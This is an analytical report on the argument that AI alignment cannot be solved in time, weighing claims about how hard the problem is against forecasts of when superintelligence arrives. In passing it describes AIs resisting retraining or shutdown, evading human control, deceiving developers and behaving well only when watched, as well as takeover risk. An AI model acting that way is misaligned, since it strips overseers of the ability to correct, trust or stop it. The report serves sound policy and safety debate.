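# Difficulty and timing as premises of the argument that AI alignment cannot be solved in time

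## The argument and its premises

In artificial intelligence research, alignment means getting an AI system to robustly pursue the goals its developers intend. The system should keep pursuing those goals in situations nobody tested, and as it becomes far more capable. A chatbot's polite answers in testing are only weak evidence of this. Researchers worry most about superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all or nearly all cognitive work, which nobody has built yet. Some researchers expect the leading AI companies to build it before anyone knows how to align it, and they want governments to make the companies stop.

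One of the shortest versions of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI writes that alignment is "not on track to be solved" by the time the leading AI companies build AI that is smarter than people, and it expects humanity to die out as a result unless something changes. It concludes that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started MIRI in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but within three years he had decided that aligning such a machine would be a problem, and most of MIRI's research turned to that. By 2020 its leadership doubted that existing lines of research, its own or the field's, would produce results "in time". In a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that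 "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

Many people well outside MIRI share the worry. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method behind ChatGPT, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes for misbehaving AI. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and that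 the world should probably slow down now.

Few of these people claim that alignment is impossible. In *Written statement* (2023), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a US Senate forum that the organisation remained hopeful. He wrote that a large, "plausibly multi-generational" research effort would eventually solve the problem, but that time seemed to be running short. "Cannot be solved in time" is therefore a claim about the deadline. "Not on track" is a forecast that assumes people carry on as they are, and more effort might change it. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%.

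Proposals also vary. Here, a halt means an enforced stop to the development of more capable frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day), and a pause is a halt of short or fixed length. Enforcement matters because if one company stops alone, its rivals continue. MIRI's *The Problem*, the organisation's long statement of its case, therefore calls for an effective worldwide ban and tight control over the factors of production. Some campaigners also want individual companies and countries to stop regardless of what their rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause, calls this "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA) and thinks it damages the fallback plans. Zvi disagrees at length in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

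A halt also doesn't have to cover all of AI. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Soares, MIRI's president, wants to end the training of general-purpose systems while developers continue work on narrower tools for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. Any halt not meant to be permanent needs an exit condition, which is what must be true before governments lift it.

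### From the premises to the demand

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence that nobody has aligned would be catastrophic.
2. Aligning superintelligence needs far more work, or far better work, than researchers are on course to do (the difficulty premise).
3. Dangerous systems will, or may, arrive before researchers finish that work (the timing premise).
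4. A halt can delay the arrival while the work goes on.
5. So governments should impose a halt.

The rest of this report examines the difficulty and timing premises. It grants the other two for the sake of argument, which is a large concession because people dispute both.

Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, holds that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. MIRI argues in its statement that a capable system with the wrong goals would treat attempts to retrain it or switch it off as obstacles to those goals, and would be better at evading human control than people are at stopping it. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the concept of intelligence behind this argument. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes him as saying that any intelligent system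 solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only that the trend continue past the human level. This answers the objection to the concept but leaves open how much slow experiments would hold back a system that had already passed that level.

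For the argument to work, "catastrophic" must also mean irreversible. If developers could switch off a failed superintelligence and try again, they could finish the alignment work after building it, much as engineers fix most things. MIRI uses the term "first critical try" for the first operation of a system so dangerous that nobody can correct a failure afterwards. The alignment work has to be finished before that try.

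In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI says it is pessimistic that technical research will produce results in time unless policy gives the field longer to work. According to the update, Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of cognitive ability, and should first enhance human cognition so that smarter people can take on the problem. Under that plan, a halt would have to last long enough for both the enhancement and the alignment research.

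Some doubters of this premise fear that a delay would not last, while others fear that it would be hard to end. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview in which Christiano warns that if a company produced a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. He still wants to slow down, but before such a system exists, and to fix security in the meantime. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that the momentum of investment drives much of AI progress and would be hard to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter". wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

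The four premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, which also requires that the delay do more good than harm and that governments be capable of running it. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter separated MIRI's thesis that smarter-than-human AI would bring catastrophe if developers built it this decade from its thesis that the best or only remedy is not to build it for a long time. A reader can accept the first without the second. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd makes the remedy depend on how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, he writes, "we must Shut It Down or likely die", and if it is less difficult, people should mostly work hard on alignment. A reply to him points out that someone may rate the danger high but expect government involvement to make things worse, or rate it fairly low but still want governments to end the race between developers.

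An older forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, shows that worry about alignment need not lead to support for a halt. Its author doubts that using weaker AI systems to align stronger ones will leave anyone confident of success, and says it "really shouldn't be our only plan". But the author also sees a danger that doubt about alignment might block a deployment that ought to go ahead, for instance to beat China. Someone with that worry has reason both to want better research and to be wary of a halt.

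### Why the argument needs both

Two dates make the relation between difficulty and timing easier to see. The solution date is the date by which researchers have solved alignment well enough to build superintelligence safely. The arrival date is the date on which someone first builds AI capable of permanently overpowering humanity. (MIRI's "smarter-than-human AI" is a slightly different milestone, since a system might outthink people for a while before it had the means to overpower them.) Leave both dates where they would fall without a halt. The emergency that MIRI describes exists if

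arrival date < solution date,

and the distance between the two is the time that a halt would have to supply, assuming that research continues at the same pace during it.

The argument that alignment cannot be solved in time depends on both how hard alignment is and how soon superintelligence will arrive. If alignment needs 200 years of research and nobody will manage to build superintelligence for 300, the problem is extraordinarily hard, but there is a century to spare. A government might fund some mathematicians in that case, but it would have no reason to inspect data centres. If superintelligence is eighteen months away and the last piece of alignment will take six months, there is enough time to finish, though not much, and the sensible policy is to make sure that every developer uses the result. These numbers produce an emergency only if 200 years of work must be done in eighteen months.

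MIRI's phrase "not on track" combines a claim about how difficult alignment is with a claim about how much time there is to solve it. People who all sound worried can disagree considerably about each. MIRI could easily see alignment taking "multiple generations of researchers", and would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. If alignment takes two generations of 25 years each, it will be solved thirty years after such AI arrives, even if the AI takes twenty years to arrive.

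The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, in a critique of MIRI's statement, is about 70% confident that the field already has the basic ideas it needs. On that view, much of the remaining difficulty is in telling the good ideas from the bad and organising them into a strategy. That sounds manageable over twenty years. But Zvi quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel as saying that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Sorting and organising the ideas might well take longer than that. So the same optimistic estimate of difficulty can be consistent with a halt or make one seem unnecessary, depending on when superintelligence arrives, which the estimate doesn't cover.

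### The counterfactual test

The phrase "not in time" covers claims about both difficulty and timing, so two people can sign the same petition for quite different reasons. A reader can tell these reasons apart by changing one premise while holding the other fixed, then checking whether each person's demand still follows.

Imagine two advocates, Ruth and Daniel, who both want a halt to AI development to begin this year. Both expect advanced AI to arrive in two years, but Ruth thinks alignment will take twenty years and Daniel thinks it will take a hundred. Now suppose they learn that advanced AI is fifty years away and that alignment is exactly as hard as they had believed. Ruth drops her demand, because twenty years of work fit into fifty, and she would rather raise money for research. Daniel still wants a halt, because on his estimate the work would finish fifty years late. He might concede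 that the halt could start later than this year. But he could also argue against waiting by citing MIRI's point that a shutdown becomes more costly and difficult as the world economy grows entangled with AI.

So Ruth relies mainly on the timing premise and Daniel mainly on the difficulty premise, but each needs some of both. If the arrival date is again two years away and the difficulty is halved, both still want the halt, since ten years and fifty years of work are each more than two. If only one year of work remains, neither has a case. Ruth's demand therefore does depend on alignment being hard, but with the deadline so close, it doesn't have to be very hard. The size of the imagined change also matters, since Daniel too would have dropped his demand if the arrival date had moved by 150 years.

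Real advocates seldom publish a pair of dates, so the test usually has to rely on what they have written about research and forecasts. Their exit conditions are useful here because they state what would change the advocate's mind. Bourgon wants no smarter-than-human AI until there is broad scientific consensus that "we fully understand the relevant phenomena and it is safe to proceed". He also wants developers to be able to keep such systems out of the hands of malicious or incautious actors. If researchers solved alignment tomorrow and everyone agreed that they had, this security condition would still be unmet. An advocate who held out for it would be asking for a halt for a reason other than the difficulty of alignment or the date when smarter-than-human AI arrives.

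## What it means for alignment to be hard

Someone who calls alignment hard may mean any of several things:

1. Alignment is impossible, now and in a thousand years.
2. Alignment is unforgiving, because researchers have to succeed on the first critical try.
3. Alignment is neglected. Researchers could solve it, but too few people work on it, or too few work on it well.
4. Alignment is long. It needs decades of research, and extra people can't compress them.

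Each kind of difficulty calls for a different halt to AI development. A ten-year halt wouldn't help if alignment is impossible. It might be enough if the problem is neglected and the time is spent recruiting researchers, but it would be far too short if the problem needs thirty years of research. If the problem is unforgiving, the length of the halt matters less than how much people understand by the end of it. The field's record so far doesn't settle which claim is true. MIRI worked on alignment for nearly two decades without solving it, which is consistent with the problem being impossible, taking sixty years, or needing far more than a small nonprofit could provide.

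### Could it be impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that people could ever control an AI much smarter than themselves. In 2021 he wrote that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. He added that computer scientists usually check that a problem doesn't belong to a class of unsolvable ones before they invest in it. His complaint about the field's habits is reasonable, but engineers have built many things without first proving them possible, and the lack of a proof doesn't show that the control problem is unsolvable.

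Forrest Landry has gone further and tried to show that the problem is unsolvable. His supporters have defended his reasoning on the Effective Altruism Forum, and they compare safe AI to the perpetual motion machine, which clever people wasted centuries trying to build. He argues that an AI system has finite hardware and acts in a world far more complicated than itself, so it can't measure or predict every physical effect of its own operation. To stay safe, it would have to detect and correct the harmful effects, but a tiny effect can grow into a large one before it does. Over many generations of machinery, the effects that happen to keep the machinery going will accumulate, much as useful mutations do in living things. Because machines can run at temperatures and pressures that would kill a person, the Earth would drift towards conditions that suit machines and not people, and nobody, including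 the AI, could stop it.

A critic on the forum answered that an aligned AI would notice this danger and prevent it, for instance by making its successors extremely resistant to copying errors. A defender replied that this assumes the control that Landry argues is out of reach. That reply is fair, but Landry still needs to show that an AI couldn't hold the conditions for human life within bounds, and the fact that it can't model everything doesn't establish that. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without modelling individual air molecules, because it only has to hold one quantity within bounds.

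He also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It says that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem is true, but a programmer who wants a guarantee doesn't need a method that works on every possible program. They can write one of the many programs for which a proof exists. (Whether anyone could write a superintelligence that way is another matter. Developers train today's neural networks and don't write them line by line, which makes proofs about them very hard to come by.)

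Another argument for impossibility is that people, companies, countries and animal species want incompatible things, so no AI could be aligned with all of them. That is probably correct, but aligning an AI with all of them is a much more ambitious goal than getting it to pursue what its developers intend. One reply on the forum was that a superintelligence aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humans. Many people would hate to see one company's staff hold that much power, and with good reason, but that is a different problem from an AI that nobody controls.

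If alignment is impossible, any date for AI's arrival is too early, and forecasts matter only for deciding how quickly to begin the ban. No one could ever meet the condition for lifting the ban, so it would have to be permanent, which is a much larger request than a pause of any length. A supporter of Landry's position pointed out that the funder Open Philanthropy had bet tens of millions of dollars on alignment being solvable, and suggested spending a few million on investigating whether it isn't. This seems worth doing even if the chance of a proof is small, provided that the proof covers the kind of safety people need, since governments would learn very little from a proof that perfect control is impossible.

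### One try

In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), an essay hosted on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky explicitly denies that alignment is impossible, though the essay is so gloomy that a reader could easily think he is claiming that. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

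The textbook would contain simple ideas that work. Yudkowsky's example is the activation function, a small formula that each artificial neuron in a network applies to its input. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that carries the training signal back through many layers very poorly. Its replacement, ReLU, is max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU is very easy to compute and works much better, but the field took decades to discover, test and adopt it. He thinks the first people to build a dangerous AI will be using the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

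He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. An argument like Landry's, that nobody can rule out drift for ever, doesn't show that such a low standard can't be met.

Most of the danger, in his view, comes from having only one try. Developers can experiment on systems too weak to do much harm, but what they learn has to carry over to systems strong enough to kill everyone, and some problems may not show up until then. One is an AI that behaves well because it knows that people are watching, which makes its good behavior weaker evidence of what it would do unsupervised. Yudkowsky suggests assuming, for want of better information, that this problem falls in the middle of the order in which alignment problems appear. On that assumption, about half of them would first appear after the AI can already deceive its developers. Researchers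 can try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory, but this works only if they foresee all the dangerous ones and their fixes still hold in a much more capable system.

Yudkowsky presents the "half" as a guess. A more serious objection is that AI may go from harmless to lethal gradually. One commenter on a later post by Soares expects AI to take at least a few years to get from the level of a dull person to that of the mathematician John von Neumann, and longer to go far beyond him. In that case each system would resemble the one before it, and alignment methods might keep slightly ahead of the systems that need them. Developers would get many small scares to learn from before the first critical try. There would still be a first system capable of overpowering everyone, but it might surprise developers less.

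Yudkowsky treats the deadline as a separate difficulty. He writes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. An agreement among the big developers only postpones the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. He thinks either difficulty alone would be a terrible threat to humanity by historical standards, whether researchers faced a deadline with unlimited safe retries or had only one try with unlimited time.

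A halt would give researchers more time, but it would not let them retry after a failure. Even after fifty years without new frontier AI, somebody would still have to switch on the first dangerous system, with only one chance to get it right. Yudkowsky's remark that nothing on his list is impossible assumes both a hundred years and unlimited retries, and no treaty can supply the retries. So an advocate of a halt who thinks alignment is unforgiving can't just say how many years it should last. They need a test of readiness, which nobody can run on the dangerous system itself. Bourgon's demand for a broad scientific consensus is one substitute for such a test. Enhancing human cognition first is perhaps another, since smarter researchers might be better at telling when they are ready.

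### Too few people

Leopold Aschenbrenner was far more optimistic. In a 2023 forum post, he argued that alignment was being neglected, based mostly on how few people worked on it. He estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning in total. OpenAI, with around 400 staff, had about seven people on its team for aligning superhuman systems. These figures are now out of date, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers. He wrote that the effort put into alignment wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence that the problem was intractable.

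He compared the situation to February 2020, when a few laboratories with small grants were doing basic research on vaccines and nobody had yet launched a crash programme. If that's the right comparison, the remedy is a crash programme. A halt would give the programme more time, but without the programme it would leave 300 people working on the problem for a few more years. Someone who thinks alignment is merely neglected should therefore judge a proposed halt partly by its effect on research, and might even reject the halt if they could have the programme instead.

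Yudkowsky agrees that the effort is inadequate but disagrees about how to fix it. In the essay on MIRI's site, he says that researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and that the field cannot recognise real progress, so a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise". Aschenbrenner also thought that most existing work missed the point, but he expected good machine learning researchers to put this right because alignment was becoming a subject on which they could run experiments. More money should help if researchers can use experiments on current systems to tell good ideas from bad ones. But if the important mistakes show up only on the first critical try, some wrong ideas will do well in the experiments, and extra funding will pay for more of them.

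A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong made this point in April 2022, beneath the post in which Yudkowsky suggested that humanity should try to "die with dignity". Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, had guessed that Yudkowsky was more confident about alignment being hard than about when AGI would come. The commenter accepted that alignment is hard, but wrote that this didn't mean the field would still fail with a hundred times as many people. Fewer than 500 people had ever worked on the problem. Because geniuses are rare, the commenter argued, the field had probably not found the best ones, and the next 50,000 people could make an enormous difference.

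The commenter said MIRI needed a different kind of argument to be almost certain of failure. It could produce evidence that the work is serial, so that extra people can't speed it up much. It could sort all the plausible approaches into classes and show why each class is hopeless, perhaps with a $10 million prize for each such result. Or it could claim that its researchers are already the best in the world, and that half of the theoretical computer scientists at the top hundred American universities wouldn't find much that MIRI had missed. The commenter hadn't seen anyone make any of these arguments, and had found it "wasn't that hard" to come up with new ideas near the research frontier.

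The replies directly beneath the comment mostly praised it, and none supplied the argument about serial work. The commenter then weakened their own case in a different way. They had written that the whole plan depended on having until at least 2035, but within about a week new results from Google and others persuaded them that 5 to 15 years was more plausible. They published *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), in which they gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous in three to seven years. On 10 April they withdrew the call for an alarm as rash but stood by the probabilities. Recruiting half the theoretical computer scientists at the top universities would take time, so that plan too depends on the timing premise being false, or at least overstated.

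### Work that extra people can't speed up

Soares offered something like the missing argument later in 2022, when he objected to researchers who speed up AI in the hope of learning about alignment along the way. In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year pieces, so 180 people working at the same time could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that each need 25 years of serial research time, which means that adding people doesn't finish them any sooner. The whole project therefore takes at least 25 years, even if people work on all four long pieces at the same time.

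With N researchers, all competent and all working from the first day, the shortest possible time in years is

T(N) = max(25, 1000/N).

| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
| 400 | 25 |
| 4,000 | 25 |

Each additional researcher shortens the work until there are forty, after which adding more makes no difference. If AGI is 26 years away, forty researchers finish with a year to spare. Suppose a well-meaning project brings AGI forward by two years but also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work at once. The long pieces still take 25 years, and AGI now arrives in 24, so everyone dies a year before the solution is ready. Even ten thousand new researchers would not change this, but a two-year halt would return AGI's arrival to year 26.

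Soares allowed for ineffective researchers, which this calculation does not. He suggested that the divisible part might take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half of the time. That comes to one effective researcher in twenty. If the same discount applied to the whole field, Aschenbrenner's 300 people would amount to fifteen and would need about 67 years. The field would have to grow to 800 people before it hit the 25-year limit, so even in this model, recruiting helps a great deal until then. Soares and the LessWrong commenter could both be right, because going from ten effective researchers to a thousand cuts the job from 100 years to 25, which is soon enough if AGI is thirty years away but too late if it is five.

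Soares calls the model a toy, and its numbers are made up. The argument depends on whether real alignment work contains anything like the 25-year pieces. He doubts that anyone could have found general relativity, or rebuilt algebraic geometry as Alexander Grothendieck did, without going away for some years to rethink the basic concepts. He also thinks that technical fields tend to grow up around slightly wrong ideas, and that the next generation has to learn the subject through those ideas before anyone is both expert enough to see what is wrong and young enough to start again. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however important the field has become by then. Watching how current models behave is different, because many people can do it at once, each with a different model.

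A reader objected that all these examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial work people do, whereas engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as countries have found in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't engineering yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, and that many engineers can help build one once somebody does. I think this correctly identifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Aschenbrenner believed that alignment was already a machine learning problem, so on his view many engineers could start work immediately.

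History also gives a wider range than 25 years. Einstein took about eight, from 1907 to 1915, to get to general relativity. David Hilbert posed his decision problem, which asks whether a mechanical procedure can settle every question in formal logic, in 1928, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had answered it by 1936. Physicists needed about 25 years to get from Max Planck's first paper on the quantum to a working quantum mechanics. Soares also chose famous cases, and a problem that somebody cleared up in eighteen months is less likely to become famous. But eighteen months of unavoidable thinking is still too much if AGI is a year away. (AI systems that think faster than people might shorten the wait, if anyone could trust their work.)

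In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", in the sense that a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a talented newcomer starts in a new direction and doesn't speed up anyone else's work. The field then gets more attempts at the problem, each about as slow as before. Extra attempts are worth having, particularly if the commenter was right about rare geniuses, since a newcomer may pick a much shorter route. But they improve the odds of success more than they speed up any particular project.

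These two posts state the serial claim clearly and give some reason to believe it, but they fall short of what the commenter asked for. Soares offers an impression of his colleagues and some analogies with physics and mathematics, and nobody seems to have produced the catalogue of hopeless approaches. The claim may also apply to only one kind of success. Another reader of the toy model found it persuasive if solving alignment means finding a complete theory. If rough methods that work on the next generation of systems are good enough, there may be no piece of the work that has to take 25 years.

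Under the serial claim, a halt has a minimum useful length. A six-month halt is no use if the work takes 25 years, except as practice for a longer one. The LessWrong commenter guessed that an agreement between the United States and China to restrict AI chips could last for a decade but probably not for two. That would be long enough for work like Einstein's but not for work like Planck's. The halt would also have to let alignment research continue, because time when nobody is allowed to do that research doesn't count toward the years it needs.

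The length of the pause needed also depends on which problems must be solved before it ends. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, faults early AI safety researchers for paying too little attention to the possibility that alignment isn't feasible in the relevant time without a long pause. He thinks some other problems probably need a pause too, perhaps of several decades. One is the welfare of AI systems, which may depend on understanding consciousness, a problem philosophers have worked on for more than 25 years without solving. An advocate who requires solutions to such problems as well is asking for a longer pause than alignment alone would justify.

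### Putting difficulty on a scale

In March 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described three scenarios for how difficult alignment could be. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people can't control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one. Yudkowsky's position doesn't fit any of these well, because he thinks the problem is solvable but people will fail to solve it before the deadline, and the scenarios don't include a deadline.

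Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, later drew a finer scale of difficulty and used it to compare different people's views. It runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. (P versus NP, posed in 1971 and still unsolved, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Readers have disagreed about what the comparisons mean. One took the steam engine mark to mean that making AI safe takes as much total effort as inventing the steam engine did, regardless of how people spend it. Another reading is that the safety problems would resemble those of the steam engine.

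On either reading, Olah's examples left more room for failure than the problem Yudkowsky describes. Steam boilers blew up and killed people throughout the nineteenth century, and engineers learned to build better ones. A fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test in 1967, and NASA then redesigned the capsule and flew a crew the following year. Even if alignment took no more work than the steam engine, nobody could learn from a first failure that killed everyone.

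Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, still uses Olah's scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He writes that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, alignment is at the trivial or steam engine end of the scale, and he doesn't expect them to fail. But he sees little evidence to rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close. Another forum writer doubts that people would solve even a problem as hard as the steam engine unless governments and developers start to take the risk of extinction more seriously.

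A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more optimistic than Hubinger. They point to probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, which did extremely well at spotting deception in a model that researchers had trained to deceive. They also expect that the misaligned personalities a model picks up from human writing will stay at a human level, and so won't get much harder to catch. The probe result is real evidence against the top of Olah's scale, but weaker evidence about the first critical try, because the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do and the model couldn't overpower anyone.

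*How hard a problem is alignment?* draws different policy conclusions for different levels of difficulty. Good evidence that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program was would be a reason to spend as much as Apollo did, about $200 billion at today's prices. If there were good evidence that alignment is close to impossible, that would be a decisive argument for enforcing a pause before anyone builds AGI. The post's guess is that the field has done 10% to 20% of the work and isn't on track to finish in time. It recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

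A calculation shows why it calls for both. If the total finished work keeps doubling at a steady rate, a field that has done 10% to 20% of the job needs between 2.3 and 3.3 more doublings. At three years per doubling, that is seven to ten years. Doubling the growth rate would cut this to between three and a half and five years, which could easily determine whether the work is finished before AGI arrives. But the calculation assumes that all the remaining work divides as neatly as the 900 person-years in Soares's model. If the remaining work includes an eight-year piece that can't be divided and that nobody has started, finishing will take at least eight years, however fast the field grows.

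## What it means for superintelligence to come too soon

Whether eight more years of research is too many depends on when dangerous AI arrives. People who say that it will arrive too soon may be making any of three claims:

1. Near arrival: the arrival date is probably only a few years off.
2. Unknown date: nobody knows the arrival date, and nobody can rule out an early one.
3. Late solution: whenever dangerous AI arrives, it will arrive before researchers have solved alignment.

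Write A for the number of years until the arrival date and S for the number until the solution date, and let "a few years" mean five. The claims are then

near arrival: P(A < 5) > 1/2

unknown date: P(A < 5) > p

late solution: P(A < S) is close to 1

where p is the smallest chance of an early arrival that a person thinks worth acting on.

Suppose a forecaster whom everyone trusts gives a 15% chance of arrival within five years and a 50% chance within 25. That would refute the claim that arrival is near. The unknown-date claim would still stand for anyone willing to act on a 10% chance. Engineers would close a bridge if they thought it had a 15% chance of collapsing within five years, though halting AI would be much more disruptive. The late-solution claim would also stand, because the forecaster hasn't estimated S, and if alignment needs sixty years, arrival in 25 years would still be too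 soon.

The late-solution claim, that alignment will be solved only after superintelligence arrives, can be false even if superintelligence arrives soon. Someone can also hold the claim while expecting superintelligence in 2090, if they expect alignment to be solved in 2120. Most of what the claim asserts comes from the difficulty premise. One reason to believe it regardless of the arrival date is that researchers may be able to finish alignment only by experimenting on systems that are already nearly dangerous. A later arrival would then delay the solution too, so it would help less than it seems.

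### Acting without a date

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the arrival date of superintelligence is unknown in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book calling for a worldwide ban. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* they compare their position to that of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first saw that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. In 1939 Szilard wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. The first test came six years later, but he couldn't have given that timeline in the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares say it can be an easy call that a technology is possible and will matter, but the year it will arrive is a hard call, which they don't claim to be able to make.

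They chose a technology that came quickly. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, and seventy years later no fusion power station exists. His error is consistent with the point about hard calls, but it shows that predictions can be too early as well as too late. Szilard's letter was also a request for research, and the American government's first grant for the work was $6,000. A government can reasonably spend that much on a possibility that would not justify a worldwide ban.

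Their other evidence is the record of forecasters. In 2021, the forecast on the site Metaculus was that the first "truly general AI" would arrive in 2049. That date moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the modest conclusion that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it's far away. They also draw the much stronger conclusion that there's a good chance nobody will know until it is too late for governments to act.

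The modest conclusion seems right, but not knowing when superintelligence will arrive can't by itself justify a halt, because the same ignorance would have justified one sixty years ago. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Nobody could have proved him wrong then, but a ban on computer research that year would have prevented no catastrophe for at least six decades. So the unknown-date claim needs some reason to think that an early arrival is more likely now than it was in 1965. There are plenty of reasons, including what current systems can do, but anyone who gives them is making a rough forecast.

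Yudkowsky has little patience with questions about timelines. "What is this obsession with timelines?" he asked the New York Times, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. The article paraphrases him as saying that it is reckless to put off regulation on the grounds that a breakthrough might be ten, twenty or fifty years away. Still, he has a rough timeline of his own. At the start of DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, he tells the reporter that there is a 99.5% chance that AI will kill him. To be that sure of how a living adult will die, he must also be sure that the cause will arrive within a few decades. In December 2022 he guessed on Twitter that AGI would take "surprisingly long" from there. He added that parents conceiving that day might have a fair chance of seeing their child reach kindergarten, so he counted roughly five years as surprisingly long.

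### What the forecasts are of

No prominent forecast is of the arrival date itself. Forecasters pick events that are easier to recognise.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts several AI milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher meets a similar test, with research staff in place of software engineers. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder would probably come before the arrival date, because writing software is only part of what a takeover would require. The group published its August forecasts in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,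 and its November forecasts in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

The most cautious of the well-known forecasts comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast the year in which most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. That year could come after a dangerous system arrives, because a company might build one well before it could sell a system that cheap and versatile. It could also come before, because a system could do office work very well without being able to overpower anyone.

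| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
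| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

The 2050 figure assumes that the panel will reach such agreement before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. If it does, the expert gives a 25% chance that this happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% unconditional chance by 2039, so the panel's view counts against arrival within the next thirteen years but doesn't rule it out.

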